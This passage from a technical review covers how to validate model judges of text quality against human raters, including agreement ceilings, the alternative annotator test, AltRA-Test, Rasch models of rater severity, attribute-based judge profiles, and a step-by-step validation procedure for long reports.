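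The study's main weakness is that it didn't collect response sets from people. The existing human data held only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. When the probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the divergence measure chose judges nearly as good as those chosen with response sets. The study therefore shows that standard validation can pick a much worse judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

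The tasks also involve short texts, including checking whether summaries are fluent or consistent with their sources and whether online comments are toxic. The reasoning should also apply to long reports, where a word like "comprehensive" has several fair readings, but the size of the effect there is unknown. The method needs a fixed set of options, so it doesn't apply to continuous scores. Collecting response sets for long reports should add relatively little work, because ticking a second box takes seconds, far less time than reading the report.

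### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat the agreement between human raters as the upper limit on how well a judge can agree with them. That limit can be too low when the judge is compared with a majority vote, as with the expert preferences that Lv and colleagues collected. Even a judge no better than a single rater can exceed it. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each rater picks it 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a majority of five picks the better report about 90% of the time. An independent judge that is also right 75% of the time would agree with that majority about 70% of the time.

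| How often the judge picks the better report | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (like one rater) | 62.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 82% |
| 100% | 75% | 90% |

In the first row, the judge is exactly as good as a single rater, but it looks better because it matches the majority 70% of the time, while raters agree with each other 62.5% of the time.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports an example of this effect. Four people and a model judge rated 168 images. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, averaged 0.531 between pairs of people and ranged from 0.532 to 0.581 between the judge and each person. Between the judge and the majority rating it was 0.729, higher than for any two people. The pairwise figures suggest that the judge is about as good as a typical rater, or slightly better. Most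 of the increase to 0.729 comes from combining the people's ratings.

*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which covers the quality of scientific figures, reports an even wider gap. Its judge was within one point of the raters' mean score 93.4% of the time, while two raters were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper notes that these are different quantities, so the gap is not evidence that the judge is superhuman.

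A fairer test compares both the judge and a single rater with the rest of the group. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) comes close to this by using the average correlation between one rater and the group's combined ratings as an upper bound, though it notes that models may exceed it. But the combined ratings include the rater's own, which makes the human figure a little too high.

#### Agreeing with a mistaken majority

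A judge can also match the majority because both make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs of heat pump reports, the longer report contains a serious error that most raters miss. The majority picks the wrong report in those 20 pairs and the right one in the other 80. A judge that makes the same 20 mistakes and no others will agree with the majority 100% of the time, while a judge that is right about every pair will agree only 80% of the time.

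*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a condition that rules this out. A judge's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority if, on items where the majority is wrong, the judge is still more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The first judge in the example breaks this condition, and its accuracy is 80% even though its agreement is 100%. An evaluator can't check the condition from agreement figures alone. People and model judges may share a liking for long reports, which is the kind of habit that would break the condition.

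Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), models and people assigned labels such as "answered" and "not addressed" to 90 items in an astronomy study. The kappa between two leading models from different companies was 0.60, compared with 0.17 between two human raters. The judge agreed with the expert about as well as another person did, but that agreement was low.

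### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a formal test of whether a model judge can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three experts and a model judge each choose between the two reports in 100 pairs. The evaluator sets the first expert aside and checks, for each pair, whether that expert or the judge agrees more with the other two experts. They might tie on 62 pairs, with the expert agreeing more on 22 and the judge on 16. Counting ties for both, the expert does at least as well as the judge on 84% of pairs, and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 78%.

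The judge is six points behind, but it can still win this comparison because the test includes an allowance for its lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 10 points when the raters are crowd workers, 15 when they are trained and 20 when they are experts. A t-test then checks whether the judge's deficit is reliably smaller than the allowance. With an allowance of 20 points, t = (0.06 − 0.20) ÷ 0.061 = −2.3, which is significant before any correction for testing several experts, but the result is not significant with an allowance of 10 points.

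The evaluator repeats this for each expert, applies the correction, and passes the judge if it wins against at least half the experts. A judge that passes may therefore be worse than the people it replaces. An allowance of 20 points is generous, and anyone who reads that a judge has passed should check the allowance first.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one set of instructions. Results within a dataset varied with the quality being rated. On summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and factual consistency. Similarly, a judge that passes for the readability of heat pump reports might still fail for their coverage.

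They also prove that the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority answer or, for numerical scores, the mean, as Judge B does in the opening example. The test suits an evaluator who wants one shared answer, but a judge that reproduces the raters' split would do worse on it.

#### When each expert reads different reports

The original test works best when the same people rate every item, which is rarely practical for long reports. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not require this. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the swap raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than a set fraction, which is a tenth by default. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement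 is 0.60, so alpha must fall by less than 0.06.

About 100 items are often enough to test a judge. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt. With the best prompting technique for each judge, the number rose to 95, but this figure is optimistic because the technique was chosen after seeing the results.

One image dataset has known correct labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompting technique were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

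The test becomes unreliable when human raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The story raters described earlier had an alpha of 0.070, which is too low for the test.

A judge can also pass when all raters are pooled but fail when tested against a smaller group of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the pooled test. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three all failed with Latinx raters. With so many small groups, some failures could be due to chance, and one unusual set of ratings could make all three models fail. The results are still a good reason to test the main groups of readers separately.

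### Strict raters and weak texts

If a strict expert happens to read one heat pump report and a lenient expert reads another, their raw scores say as much about the experts as about the reports. *Rasch models*, which come from educational and psychological testing, estimate the two influences separately. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to model judges. Adapted to reports, it is

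log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality of text − difficulty of criterion − severity of rater − threshold for k

Suppose a report has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold is 0. For a strict rater with a severity of 1.0, the right-hand side is −0.5, so the rater picks the higher of the two adjacent scores 38% of the time. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0, and the rater picks the higher score 73% of the time. Fitting the model to the scores gives estimates of all these values, as long as the sets of reports that the raters score overlap enough to connect the raters.

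Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine models with human raters on social media comments, using ten questions about how hateful each comment was. A scale based only on the models' ratings put the comments in almost the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.916. However, the models applied a much higher threshold than people did on the most extreme questions, such as whether a comment calls for violence.

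The models also used some of the answer options badly. On a five-point scale, each step up should require a more extreme comment than the last. On three questions, including the one about violence, the steps were out of order, which usually means that raters hardly use some of the middle options. Yet the models' alpha on violence was 0.758, so judges can agree closely even when the scale doesn't work. Merging some of the options may be the best remedy.

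This evidence comes from short comments, and long reports may violate the model's assumption that quality is a single scale on which raters differ only in strictness. If the finance director values the cost analysis and the tenants' representative values the section on noise, neither is stricter. Their scores would fit the model poorly, which is a useful warning, but strictness alone can't describe the difference between them.

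### What each judge values

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the differences a judge detects between responses from how much those differences affect its overall choice. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. They then estimated the weight each judge gave each attribute.

When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, with 57.6% agreement on the overall winner and 92.8% on attributes.

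The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the responses, as well as any comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer. The judges disagree partly because they prioritize different attributes, but they also often disagree about which response is more factually accurate.

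Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from a set of reference preferences. Average agreement with those preferences, on pairs held back for testing, rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. The gain was 3.99 points without one dataset, where clear differences in style made the preferences easy to predict. The association could use this method to score its reports once and then weight the results separately for finance staff and tenants, although the study didn't test texts as long as those reports.

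### Can a developer still rank systems?

One objection to preserving disagreement between raters is that a developer eventually has to decide which system is better, and a spread of opinions doesn't settle that question.

Suppose that finance staff prefer system A's reports to system B's in 70% of comparisons, and tenants prefer them in only 35%. A panel with equal numbers of each would favour A, by 52.5% to 47.5%, but a panel with four tenants for every member of the finance staff would favour B, by 58% to 42%. A single ranking is therefore not neutral, because it depends on whom the developer happens to recruit. A separate ranking for each group is more informative and just as usable, and a developer who needs one answer can combine the rankings with stated weights.

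Reporting an interval with a pooled ranking is less helpful here, because the interval doesn't show that two groups want different things. More ratings would narrow it around 52.5%, which describes neither group. Intervals show how much of a lead could be due to chance, so they are the right choice when raters are noisy or the reports are similar.

The objection is much stronger on cost. With 100 comparisons from finance staff, the 70% preference for A has a margin of error of about nine points. With 20, the margin is 20 points, and A's lead could just about be due to chance. A developer can pay for 100 comparisons from each of two or three groups of readers, but hardly from each of 13. It makes sense to separate only groups that are likely to make different decisions with the report, and to pool the rest.

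### A validation procedure

For a judge of long reports, the steps could be as follows.

1. Recruit raters from the people who will use the reports, and keep groups with different needs separate. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak raters make it easier for a judge to pass, so describe the raters' expertise when publishing the result.

2. Choose about 100 reports on many different questions, and have at least three people from each group rate every report. Five would be better for detecting disagreement. If 60% of a group would say "yes", three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time and five only 9%. At 15 minutes per report, roughly the pace of the experts in the ScholarQA-CS2 study, five raters would need 125 hours in total.

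3. Tell the raters who the report is for, and ask about each quality separately. Let them select every reasonable answer, or give them a clearly defined middle option. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collect both kinds for a small part of the set. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 such items worked almost as well as full response sets.

4. Choose the judge's model and instructions using other reports, so that the result isn't too optimistic, then run the judge several times on each test report.

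5. Calculate the agreement between raters first. If alpha is below 0.2, improve the question or the choice of raters before testing the judge. If the aim is one shared answer, use the alternative annotator test, or *AltRA-Test* if the raters read different reports. If the aim is to reproduce the range of opinion, use the average squared difference between the judge's and the raters' shares for each answer.

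6. Publish the raters' agreement, the allowance, and the judge's results for each quality and group, with intervals from resampling whole questions. Give separate results for reports that divided the raters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the judge did much better where agreement was higher. Include some reports with planted errors as well, because agreement with raters can't expose a mistake that they and the judge both make.
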